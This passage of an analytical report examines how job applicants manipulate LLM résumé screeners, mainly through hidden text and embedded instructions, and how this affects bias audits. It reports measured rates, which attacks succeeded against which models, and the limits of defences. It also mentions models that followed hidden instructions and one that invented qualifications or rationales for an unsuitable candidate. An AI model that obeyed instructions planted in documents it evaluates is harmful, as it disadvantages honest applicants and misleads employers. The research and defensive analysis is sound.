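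Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style audit would have called this system non-discriminatory. That is somewhat unfair to New York, where the auditor would compare the tool's selection rates, not the final hires, and wouldn't have to reach a verdict. In 2017, the agency shortlisted roughly 18% of candidates, with a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between men and women. If the two groups were about the same size, the ratio of their shortlisting rates was near 0.7, and even a simple comparison of shortlists would have revealed the gap. By 2022, the gap was down to 1.3 points and the overall rate to about 9%, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.87 on the same assumption. These figures are better evidence that an audit's result can depend on the year it is done, which is why Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas audits algorithms commercially, recommends continuous monitoring.

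Even this audit didn't test strategic inputs. Eticas begins by listing twelve kinds of risk, including security and misuse, resilience, and manipulation, but the paper says its funding conditions restricted the study to bias and fairness. It also reports that the vendor didn't tell the auditor or Barcelona Activa how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates.

Keyword stuffing was an obvious form of manipulation to check for. Analysts using the platform searched the free text of candidates' profiles for keywords, so a candidate who listed every likely keyword would presumably have appeared in more searches. It's impossible to tell from the audit's data whether anyone did this or gained from it, because the agency kept no record of the search keywords and the dataset didn't include candidates' skills or experience. A tester with access to the platform could have created two profiles for the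 same invented career, one plainly written and one stuffed with keywords, and counted how often each appeared in searches.

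## How often applicants manipulate screening tools, and how far it works

Published bias audits don't report how many applicants try to fool a tool, so the best evidence comes from a vendor's files. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained hidden text that seemed meant to influence screening. The researchers did not test whether the text changed anyone's result, so the evidence on that comes from laboratory experiments.

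### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Of the résumés, 83,277 passed through hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for text that a computer can read but a person can't see. The first uses simple rules to find such text, then asks a language model whether each passage is an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The second gives a model images of the pages along with the text extracted from the file, and asks which words are missing from the images. The team compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand:

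| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Applying these shares to each whole group gives about 724 manipulated résumés, or 1.2%. The rule-based detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, watermark remnants and oddly formatted headers.

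For the full collection, the team used only the rule-based detector, which is far cheaper. It flagged 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but they also estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags are false, so the true rate could be lower. It could also be higher. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but at the 95% confidence level, up to 3% of all unflagged résumés could still contain it, which would raise the total to about 4%. The true rate in these files is probably near 1% and very unlikely to be above 4%.

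Fewer than 10% of the flagged résumés contained instructions to a model. The hidden text was most often a list of skills. Other applicants hid descriptions of experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Nobody checked whether these claims were true, so some applicants may really have had the skills they listed.

Instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in the first set, or about one résumé in 900, and 4.3% in the second, or about one in 2,500. All were in ordinary language. The team found no text optimised by computer against a particular model, a method common in academic research on prompt injection.

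This mix matters for employers because general-purpose detectors mostly look for instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed manipulation. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé. An employer therefore learns little from hearing that a tool has a prompt-injection detector.

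### Falling rates and rising numbers

In the older collection, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, the share fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The practice is therefore older than screening by language models, and applicants in 2019 were presumably trying to get past keyword searches.

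Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This is compatible with a one-third fall in their share if the total number of résumés grew about tenfold. Recruiters have more hidden text to deal with, but the sevenfold rise is not evidence that the average applicant has become more willing to use it.

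Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the later fall, but they tested neither explanation. Applicants may also have found ways of hiding text that the detector misses.

### Which résumés contained hidden text

Differences between groups of applicants were mostly small. In the newer collection, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's, and the older collection had a similar gap. The rate for people with PhDs was about 0.6%, but that figure comes from only seven résumés in one collection and five in the other. Entry-level applicants and executives had above-average rates, while managers had the lowest.

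Résumés from Asia and Europe had somewhat higher rates than those from North America. The technology sector had the most cases because it had the most applicants, and its rate was close to average. The analysis didn't cover sex or race, so it can't show whether a filter against hidden text would affect the groups in a bias audit differently.

A résumé with hidden text also doesn't always come from a dishonest applicant. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some people may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. Max Leaming, who runs data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, suggests that recruiters or services that send out résumés may add it. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, reports his point that recruiters can earn money from a successful application. An employer that automatically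 rejects every flagged applicant will sometimes reject someone who didn't try to manipulate the screening.

### Why other estimates reach 10% and 41%

Two much higher figures appear in news coverage. ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, reports that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters.

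Leaming told Dodds that ManpowerGroup's figure covers only résumés scanned with a new system called Sophie, and that the overall share was probably a "single digit percentage". The company also counts hidden text, which may include accidents. In the hireEZ study, the simple rules flagged roughly 2% of résumés before the language model removed the accidental cases, so a looser definition can double the rate but can't easily explain a tenfold difference. ManpowerGroup may attract different applicants or send an unusual selection of résumés through Sophie.

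The 41% figure counts people instead of résumés, so it would include someone who tried hidden text once and then sent 50 ordinary applications. But that explains only some of the gap. If the people who admitted it sent as many applications as everyone else, a 1% rate would mean they used hidden text in only about one application in 40. Most people who went to the trouble of making such a file would probably use it more often.

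A likelier explanation is that many respondents understood the question differently. "Prompt injection" is a technical term, and some may have thought it covered visible keywords or a résumé written with ChatGPT. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) puts the figure at 65% in IT and 54% in banking or finance, but in the hireEZ files the rate among technology workers was between 1.0% and 1.3%.

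Greenhouse's estimate from its own platform is also lower. The company handles some 300 million applications a year and, according to The Star, estimates that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. This is compatible with the survey's finding that 22% of American hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts, because at a rate of 1%, anyone who carefully checked 25 résumés would have a 22% chance of finding at least one trick.

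The hireEZ figure deserves the most weight because the researchers looked at actual files, described their method and checked samples by hand. Greenhouse's 1% is consistent with it, though the company hasn't described its method in as much detail. The 41% figure is better evidence that job seekers are tempted to manipulate these tools than of how many résumés contain hidden text.

Even a 1% rate of hidden text in résumés matters. If those résumés are spread randomly across jobs, a job with 100 applicants has a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

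### How added text changes a ranking

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues asked two language models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In the simplest version, all ten had five years of experience. The researchers added a sentence to one résumé that praised the candidate or told the model to prefer them, but added no qualification. They then compared the candidate's rank with and without the sentence over 100 rounds.

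With DeepSeek-V3.2, the résumé gained about four places on average, whether the sentence was an instruction or praise. The maximum possible average gain was 4.5 places, because the average starting place among ten applicants is 5.5. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction gained 2.4 places and the praise only 0.6.

The average gain of 0.6 places deserves little weight. Praise improved the candidate's place in only 7.4% of rounds, so the gain in those rounds must have averaged at least 8.6 places, out of a possible nine. A few extreme rounds seem to have produced the whole effect.

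Simple arithmetic explains part of why the benefit shrank as more applicants added the same text, because only one person can finish first. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ equally qualified applicants add the text, and that the model puts all $k$ of them at the top. Their average gain is then

$$\frac{N+1}{2}-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{N-k}{2}$$

In a pool of ten, that is 4.5 places for one manipulator, 2.5 each for five and zero if everyone does it. The actual decline was steeper. With DeepSeek, the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten had added the sentence, even though there were still two honest applicants to overtake. The sentence seems to work less well when most of the résumés contain it.

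The tool can still harm honest applicants even when the benefit of manipulating it shrinks. Under the same assumptions, honest applicants lose $k/2$ places on average when $k$ applicants manipulate. With five manipulators in a pool of ten, the five honest applicants would fill the bottom five places. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the main victims, the applicants who added nothing.

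In another version, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five. When one of the weaker applicants added an instruction, they gained 6.5 places on average with DeepSeek and moved up in 93% of rounds. The five weaker applicants can't have started lower than eighth on average, so the manipulator must have finished between first and second on average, ahead of nearly all the stronger candidates. The paper's summary that weaker candidates "occasionally" overtook stronger ones is too mild for this result. With GPT-4o-mini, the same instruction gained 2.6 places and worked in 46% of rounds.

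These experiments used one job, small pools and résumés that differed mainly in years of experience. Applicants in a real pool differ more, so a single sentence should usually matter less. But real manipulation is rare, and in the experiments each manipulator gained most when few others manipulated.

### Which kinds of manipulation worked

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (December 2025) covers more models and more kinds of manipulation. Mu, Liu and colleagues paired real LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and asked nine language models, some at two reasoning settings, to classify each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden content to the profiles and counted how often the classification improved.

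The table shows attack success rates on 150 pairs. It separately lists GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at their minimal reasoning settings, where attacks succeeded far more often than against the rest.

| Hidden content | GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | All other models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the job advertisement | 82–94% | 7–23% |
| Instructions to the model | 83–92% | 8–39% |
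| Invented work experience | 97–100% | 17–46% |
| Text contradicting the job's requirements | 96–100% | 33–98% |

Keywords worked least well on most models, yet applicants use hidden skills most often in practice. Text that contradicts the job's requirements was usually the most effective in the laboratory, but it isn't among the categories that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés. Applicants apparently haven't discovered this attack or don't trust it.

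Together, the two studies give a rough estimate. Out of 1,000 applicants for a job, about ten would submit résumés with hidden text, and in nine of those the hidden text would contain no instructions. If those nine hid keywords instead, and the success rates carried over to a real screener, most of the models would give one or two of them a better classification. GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning would do so for seven or eight.

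*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found even larger differences between models. It tested a résumé with no relevant experience for a finance job, with and without finance keywords. The keywords raised the average rating from 15 to 92 out of 100 with Grok-fast, but had no effect with ChatGPT-fast or Gemini-fast. ChatGPT-fast described the version with keywords as satirical or incoherent.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can matter as much as the choice of model. In the nine-model study, attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded about 95% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting and 21% at the high setting. But for OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT OSS 120B, a higher setting lowered the rate only from 30% to 29%.

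Reasoning can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested a standard and a reasoning version of the open model Qwen 3 30B on three fictional candidates for a data science job. One was a supermarket cashier whose CV contained hidden instructions, and both versions recommended the cashier. The standard version made up technical experience, which a recruiter could check, while the reasoning version argued for cultural fit, which would be harder to refute. Wirth didn't measure how often this happens, so the example shows only that reasoning doesn't always prevent manipulation.

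When manipulation improves a candidate's classification, the new classification may be correct, because the model may have underrated the candidate at first. Mu and colleagues therefore asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 pairs. All three agreed that 19 of the candidates were unsuitable. The models rejected 95% of these candidates when there was no manipulation. Manipulation led them to upgrade 42%, averaged over all the models and kinds of attack. This is the clearest evidence that manipulation can help unsuitable candidates advance, but 19 pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

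Screening is unreliable even when nobody cheats. On 463 unmanipulated pairs, three of the models agreed on only 21%. One rated 80% of the candidates as at least a potential match, and another only 20%. An honest applicant's result may depend more on which model the employer chose than on anything another applicant has hidden.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that rewriting a résumé without changing the competence it showed reversed a large share of decisions, even with the models that were best at identifying strong candidates. The experiment covered only open-weight models, but it suggests that some applicants could also gain a good deal without deceiving anyone.

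### What the defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a sentence in the model's instructions telling it to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The second was extra training on 10,000 general examples, in which the model learned to point out an unrelated instruction that the researchers had inserted into a text. The success rates below are averages over all four kinds of hidden content.

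| Defence | Successful attacks | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46% |
| Warning | 32% | 34% |
| Extra training | 27% | 36% |
| Both | 16% | 27% |

With both defences, attacks succeeded less than half as often. But the model now rejected at least two in five of the honest candidates it had previously accepted. Some of them may have been poor matches anyway, since even experienced people disagree about who is suitable. Still, an employer that looked only at the attack success rate would miss this large side effect.

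Attacks using text that contradicted the job's requirements succeeded 81% of the time with or without the warning. Extra training helped more, but it requires access to the model, which a vendor that rents its model from another company may not have.

Barach proposes a defence that doesn't need such access. The vendor marks the applicant's text as data and tells the model never to follow instructions inside it. In Barach's test this stopped every attack, while 17% still worked against filtering alone. But the simulated screener was programmed to follow instructions only outside the marked text, so the perfect score followed from its design. A real language model might still follow instructions in the applicant's text.

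Removing text hidden from human readers before the model reads the résumé looks like a better option. Zhang and colleagues could run their rule-based detector on all 196,682 résumés for about $20. In the sample they checked, it wrongly flagged fewer than two résumés in 1,000. If the tool ignored the flagged text instead of rejecting the applicant, those mistakes would rarely hurt anyone.

### Newer models

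Most of the models in these experiments are old or small. The best evidence on newer models comes from grading rather than résumé screening. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials in which a model graded a student essay or a research paper, with or without an instruction to award full marks.

The instructions had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The same was true of Gemini 3 Pro in most conditions, but long instructions in some positions raised its scores for the research papers by more than ten percentage points. The average effect across these three models was 2.6 points, compared with nearly 20 for GPT-4o mini, one of the two models in the ranking experiments of Baxi and colleagues.

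This suggests that crude instructions have become much less effective against good models. GPT-5.2 resisted them even with reasoning switched off, whereas GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting had failed badly in the résumé study. Differences in the task and the wording of the attacks may explain some of that gap.

But Wanjura and colleagues tested only instructions, which appear in fewer than one in ten of the real résumés with hidden text. A model that ignores every instruction in a résumé may still count a hidden claim of ten years' experience, because it is supposed to use such claims to assess applicants. Subtler instructions may also work better. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI-assisted hiring, includes some designed to lower the standard of evidence without ever asking for a favourable verdict.

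The models also rarely reported the manipulation they resisted. Their output mentioned an attempt in only 1.4% of the trials with the three newer models, so an employer can't assume that there was no hidden text just because the tool didn't report any.

### Commercial screening products

None of these experiments tested a complete commercial screening product. Zhang and colleagues avoided testing attacks on live systems because that could have harmed real applicants. Their files also didn't record which applicants had advanced.

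A commercial product could be more or less vulnerable than a language model on its own. Many products first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sorting step may discard crude instructions but pass hidden skills into the comparison, which would explain why applicants prefer to hide skills. A product may also remove hidden text, or show it to a recruiter who then rejects the applicant. Kingery says people make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ.

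People in the industry say the trick rarely works now. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been "okay" two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim". Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, couldn't think of a legitimate applicant-tracking system that it would fool. They may be right about the better products, but a company can count only the attempts it catches. The Star reports that ManpowerGroup discovered some hidden prompts only after they had got past its system.

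Some applicants, however, report that hidden prompts helped them. One recent graduate told the newspaper that about 60 ordinary applications led to one interview, while about 30 with hidden prompts led to six. If both kinds of application had been equally likely to get an interview, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. But the two sets of applications went out at different times and probably to different employers, and a reporter is more likely to hear from people for whom the trick seemed to work. Another applicant got five interviews after adding hidden text, but at least one recruiter found it and rejected him.

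## How manipulation changes a fairness result

Manipulation can change the result of a bias audit even if the tool applies the same rule to everyone. If one group gains more from manipulation than another, the impact ratio rises or falls. Researchers study this as strategic classification, which treats the tool's owner and the people it evaluates as players in a game.

The employer moves first by setting a rule, such as interviewing everyone who scores at least 60. Applicants then decide whether to change what they submit, and the tool applies its rule to the changed documents. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the tool accepts document $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. Let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$, and $B$ the value of being accepted. An applicant who makes the change gains

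$$B\,[\,f(x')-f(x)\,]-c(x,x')$$

The applicant therefore manipulates only if the tool would reject the honest document and accept the changed one, and the burden of making the change is no more than $B$. That burden may be time, money, discomfort about lying or the risk of getting caught. *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023) calls $B$ the manipulation budget, because it is the largest burden anyone would accept to get past the tool.

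### A ratio that falls from 0.85 to 0.75

In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for jobs, and the tool has a fixed cut-off:

| | First group passing | Second group passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With honest documents | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| Extra passes through manipulation | 40 | 10 | |
| With documents as submitted | 240 | 180 | 0.75 |

An audit using honest test documents would report 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, while an audit of the real applications would report 0.75, below it. The auditor of the real applications would be right about the outcomes but might look for the cause in how the model treats the second group, although the model hasn't changed.

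Manipulation can also hide a disparity. Suppose that 200 people from one group and 150 from another would pass honestly, for a ratio of 0.75, and that manipulation adds ten people from the first group and 40 from the second. The totals become 210 and 190, which raises the ratio to 0.90. The audit result improves, but an honest applicant from the second group has the same chance of passing as before. If the 40 are unqualified, the employer's shortlist is also worse.

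For groups of equal size, the direction depends on a simple comparison. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ people pass honestly and manipulation adds $m_1$ and $m_2$, the new ratio is

$$\frac{s_2+m_2}{s_1+m_1}$$

As long as the first group stays ahead, this is lower than the honest ratio exactly when $m_2/m_1$ is lower than $s_2/s_1$. In the first example, $m_2/m_1$ is 0.25 and the honest ratio is 0.85, so the ratio falls. If manipulation had added 20 people from each group, the ratio would have risen to 0.86.

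The example has no limit on the number of interviews. If the employer had only 370 interview places and drew them at random from the 420 people who passed, the ratio would still be about 0.75, but around 44 of the 370 people who passed honestly would lose their interviews.

Hidden text appears in only about 1% of résumés, so it is probably too rare to cause a change this large on its own. Even if ten people in the first group used it successfully and nobody in the second group tried it, the ratio would fall only to 0.81. Rewriting a résumé with AI is far more common and could have a larger effect.

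### Why one group may gain more

One group can gain more from manipulation than another even if both are equally honest. Suppose a trick adds ten points to any score, and half the applicants in each group use it. If 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second would score less than ten points below the cut-off without the trick, it will lift about 40 people in the first group and ten in the second above the cut-off, as in the first example.

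Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this kind of difference "robustness bias". They describe an imaginary classifier that is right about everyone, yet an attacker who can alter each input by up to a fixed amount could change its decision for 70% of one subgroup and only 30% of another. It would pass most fairness measures. They measure the share of each group that the tool classifies correctly and that lies more than a given distance from the decision boundary, where the decision changes.

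They tested image classifiers, including some face classifiers, and in almost all cases found subgroups for which the classifier was less robust. They argue that audits should check for this. An attack on a face classifier usually harms the person in the photograph, but in hiring, a rejected applicant close to the cut-off can benefit from manipulation.

Unfairness and poor robustness can also share a cause. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested language models for hiring and found that the retrieval models, which pick out relevant résumés, could be about as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to changes in race or gender. Some apparent bias may therefore come from a model that overreacts to small changes of any kind. An auditor who varied only the applicant's name would miss that explanation.

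### When a tool trained to be fair becomes less fair

A vendor that finds a large gap between groups may retrain its tool to narrow it. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a tool stays fairer than an ordinary one once people manipulate their inputs. The ordinary tool maximises accuracy, while the fair one maximises a weighted mix of accuracy and fairness. In the simplest case, each tool compares a single score with a cut-off, and everyone has the same manipulation budget.

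They proved that, for some range of budgets, the fair tool becomes less fair than the ordinary one if and only if the fair tool has the higher cut-off. They measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of selection, correct acceptance or mistaken acceptance.

Manipulation has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. If everyone can add up to 20 points, a cut-off of 75 lets in everyone whose honest score is at least 55. The gap between the groups is zero when the cut-off is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does, and it is largest somewhere in between. A fair tool with a high cut-off has a small gap because it accepts few people from either group. Manipulation lowers its effective cut-off towards the point where the gap is largest. The ordinary tool started with a lower cut-off, so manipulation may already have moved it past that point.

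In an invented example, scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, averaging 60 in the first group and 50 in the second.

| Tool | Cut-off | Pass honestly | Gap | Pass if everyone can add 20 points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 50% and 25% | 25 points | 91% and 75% | 16 points |
| Fair | 75 | 16% and 5% | 11 points | 63% and 37% | 26 points |

The fair tool's gap starts at less than half the ordinary tool's but ends up much larger. The people rejected to make the tool fairer came mostly from the first group and scored just below the new cut-off, so they needed the least manipulation to be accepted again.

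The result depends on three conditions. Larger changes must be harder to make. As the score rises, the chance of being qualified and the share of people from the advantaged group must each cross their overall average only once. Estornell and colleagues found that most of the features they examined met the last two conditions at least approximately.

A vendor concerned about the four-fifths rule would probably not choose the fair tool in this example, because the rule uses a ratio instead of a difference. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 75 narrows the gap but lowers the unmanipulated impact ratio from about 0.5 to 0.3. When everyone adds 20 points, the ratio rises for both tools. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to New York's audits.

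A tool that weighs many features can become more selective and improve its ratio at the same time. In the 2023 paper, Estornell and colleagues trained tools to predict which working adults had high incomes. The ordinary tool selected 63% of men and 45% of women, and the fair one selected 42% and 39%. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose from 0.71 to 0.93, mainly because the fair tool selected fewer men. Once people could manipulate their records, the fair tool became less fair than the ordinary one at some manipulation budgets.

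The outcome was better for a tool that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Retraining lowered the selection rate for white students only slightly, from 64% to 62%, and raised it for other students from 35% to 51%. The retrained tool remained fairer than the ordinary one over a broad range of budgets. When a ratio improves, an auditor should therefore also check whether the vendor accepted more people from one group or fewer from the other.

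Across the two papers, the reversal was common but not universal. In the 2021 experiments, it appeared often in the data on law students and community crime, but rarely in the data on reoffending when the tools used several features. In the 2023 paper, which covered five datasets, reversals were most common when the training gave fairness a moderate weight. The gap disappeared with very large budgets, because everyone could pass.

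More selective tools were also harder to fool, so at some budgets the fair tool became more accurate than the ordinary one. An employer might reasonably accept a larger gap in exchange for the added accuracy, but only if it knew about both effects.

Estornell and colleagues used real datasets but simulated the manipulation. They calculated the best change for each record and assumed the person would make it. In the crime data, though, each record describes a whole community, which can't edit an application. The tools also weren't trained to handle manipulation. The researchers present the result as a caution about promises of fairness and don't argue against training tools to be fair.

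### When manipulation costs one group more

The reversal can happen even if everyone has the same budget. In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022), Keswani and Celis consider cases where one group finds it harder to change its features or starts further from the cut-off. They found that the disadvantaged group can still bear a greater burden when selection rates are equal.

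Researchers use a measure called social burden, which is the average time, money or effort that qualified people must spend to get accepted. Suppose an employer expects applicants to inflate their scores by ten points and raises its cut-off from 60 to 70. Qualified applicants with honest scores in the 60s now have to inflate their scores too. This takes one hour for members of the first group, who can afford a good career adviser, and four hours for members of the second. If they all do it, the selection rates and impact ratio stay the same, but a bias audit doesn't record that members of the second group spent four times as long to get the same result.

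Keswani and Celis propose training the tool for accuracy while limiting the gap in social burden. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) describes a 2019 result by Milli and colleagues that making a classifier more robust to manipulation can widen that gap. This applies to defences that demand more from everyone, such as a higher cut-off. Removing hidden text before scoring doesn't add to the burden, because it requires nothing from honest applicants.

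Diana and colleagues propose a different remedy. The employer still uses one rule for everyone, but chooses it by predicting how each group will respond, given that group's costs. It then minimises the error rate of whichever group has the most errors:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{g}\;\Pr[\,h(x')\neq y \mid \text{group } g\,]$$

Here $h$ is the rule, $x'$ is the document after manipulation and $y$ is whether the person is really qualified. If several rules do about equally well for the worst-off group, the employer can choose the one with the fewest errors overall. In experiments on real data with simulated manipulation, this method did better for the worst-off group than both a simple correction applied after training and tools that ignored manipulation.

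The method protects groups from errors but doesn't necessarily give them similar selection rates. A tool could satisfy it and still have an impact ratio below 0.8 if the groups' qualifications differed. Such a tool might be easier to defend in court as job-related, but it would look worse in a New York audit.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed cut-offs violate individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. If everyone can add ten points to reach a cut-off of 60, someone with an honest score of 50 gets in and someone with 49 doesn't. They suggest a partly random rule instead and show how to calculate the best one. This solves the mathematical problem, but an employer might struggle to explain a partly random decision to a rejected applicant.

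### Unequal access to AI writing tools

Using AI to write a résumé is common and doesn't require deception, which makes it a realistic example of manipulation that is easier for some applicants than others. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 57% of respondents admitted using AI to create their résumé. The researchers asked several language models to improve technology workers' résumés without adding facts, then scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job advertisement.

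When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 rewrote résumés for a product manager job, people from a different occupation scored as well as qualified people who hadn't used AI. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral made no significant difference on average. Some résumés scored worse after rewriting, and repeated rewriting added little.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if one group has a model that tends to produce better résumés, qualified members of that group are at least as likely to pass as equally qualified members of the other group. The proof assumes that the groups are otherwise identical, so any gap comes from the difference in models.

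Their remedy gives each applicant two chances, or "tickets". The employer rewrites every submitted résumé with its own model, scores both versions and uses the higher score. An applicant who has already used a good model gains little from a second rewrite, while one who wrote the résumé without a model may gain a lot.

They tested this on 520 real résumés, randomly assigning half to a group that could use GPT-4o. The table shows the gap between the groups in the share of qualified people who passed, in percentage points:

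| What the other group used | Project manager job, normal scoring | Project manager job, two tickets | Designer job, normal scoring | Designer job, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The tool passed only 11% of qualified people for the project manager job, so a ten-point gap between the two groups was large. If the groups had equal numbers of qualified people, the tool passed about 16% of the qualified people in one group and 6% in the other. The ratio was roughly 0.4, even though the groups were random.

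The small gaps in the last row are encouraging, because GPT-4o mini was free at the time. All these models are now old, and free tools may since have become good enough to remove most of the advantage of paying, though they can't help people who don't use them. Because assignment was random, the experiment also can't show whether women, older people or any ethnic group has worse access to AI in practice.

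The two-ticket method has its own risks. It is guaranteed not to widen the gap only if the employer can keep the same cut-off. The employer can do that if its model is no better than the best one available to applicants, but a stronger model might improve unqualified people's résumés so much that the cut-off has to rise. The employer's model might also invent qualifications. Cohen and colleagues found none in the résumés they checked, but they didn't check them all.

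### How realistic the assumptions are

Diana and colleagues assume that the employer knows how hard it is for each group to manipulate its scores. In their experiments they set each group's manipulation budget, but an employer would have to estimate it from very little evidence. An employer that wrongly assumed one group could manipulate easily might discount the scores of honest people who resembled that group.

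The basic model also assumes that applicants know the rule and respond optimally. Real applicants rarely know the cut-off, and Cohen and colleagues note that many will rewrite a résumé anyway because it takes little effort. Those who hide text also tend to choose keywords, which are one of the weaker tricks. Calculations that assume optimal responses therefore probably overstate how much applicants gain today, though an AI assistant that tested different versions of a résumé could bring their gains closer to the calculated ones.

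Some newer models relax these assumptions. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) considers people who know only part of a tool's fairness rule. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), people imitate others who resemble them instead of working out the best response alone. Imitation seems realistic for job applicants, who share templates and advice. It could also widen the differences between groups, because a trick that spreads among graduates of one university will mostly help people with similar backgrounds.

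The 2021 theorem assumes that people can't lie about which group they belong to. The 2023 paper also tested tools that use group membership as an input, with people able to misreport it, and the reversals were more dramatic. This matters less for hiring, where using race or sex in decisions is often illegal. A more practical problem is that applicants can decline to state their race or sex. If people who manipulate their résumés decline more often than others, the audit will leave many of them out.

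Most of these models also assume that changing a document doesn't change the person. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) distinguishes such models from work in which people really change their behaviour. An applicant who sees that a tool rewards knowledge of Python may hide the word in white text or take a course. Both can raise the score, but the course also makes the applicant better at the job. An employer should welcome a change in the impact ratio that comes from courses, but the ratio alone can't show whether the change came from courses or hidden text.

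### What researchers have observed in practice

Evidence from real hiring shows that applicants manipulate their documents, but not how this affects fairness results. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* found somewhat different rates of hidden text in different groups of applicants, so it isn't safe to assume that all groups use it equally. The paper doesn't report rates by sex or race.

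The effect of AI rewriting was measured in a laboratory, using real résumés and a working scoring program. The evidence for the fairness reversal and the unequal burdens comes from proofs and simulations. None of these papers followed a hiring tool in use and found that manipulation had changed its impact ratio. Such a change is arithmetically possible, but its usual size and direction are unknown.

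If a vendor has kept past applications, it could measure the effect of hidden text by removing that text, scoring the applications again with the same version of the tool and comparing the impact ratios before and after. Measuring the effect of AI rewriting would be harder, because the vendor seldom has the résumé that the applicant would otherwise have sent.

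## Where testing against attack is already compulsory

Few hiring rules require anyone to test a tool by attacking it, but rules in some other fields do. Phone makers try to fool their fingerprint readers with fake fingers, large European banks must hire people to break into their systems, and makers of the most powerful AI models must test them against hostile users. Car emissions tests show the risk of making such tests predictable, because for years carmakers knew exactly what the test would be.

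### Fake fingers and faces

Fingerprint and face readers are the closest parallel to résumé screeners. Both are usually learned classifiers that take their input from the person who wants to get past them. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), sets out how to test whether a reader detects a spoof. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer or certification scheme can make the test a condition of approval.

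The standard covers impostors, who try to pass as someone else, and concealers, who try to avoid recognition. An attacker may present an object, such as a fake finger, or alter their own fingerprint. Testers group spoofs into "species" by how they are made, so fake fingerprints made in the same way from the same material belong to one species, even if they copy different people's fingers.

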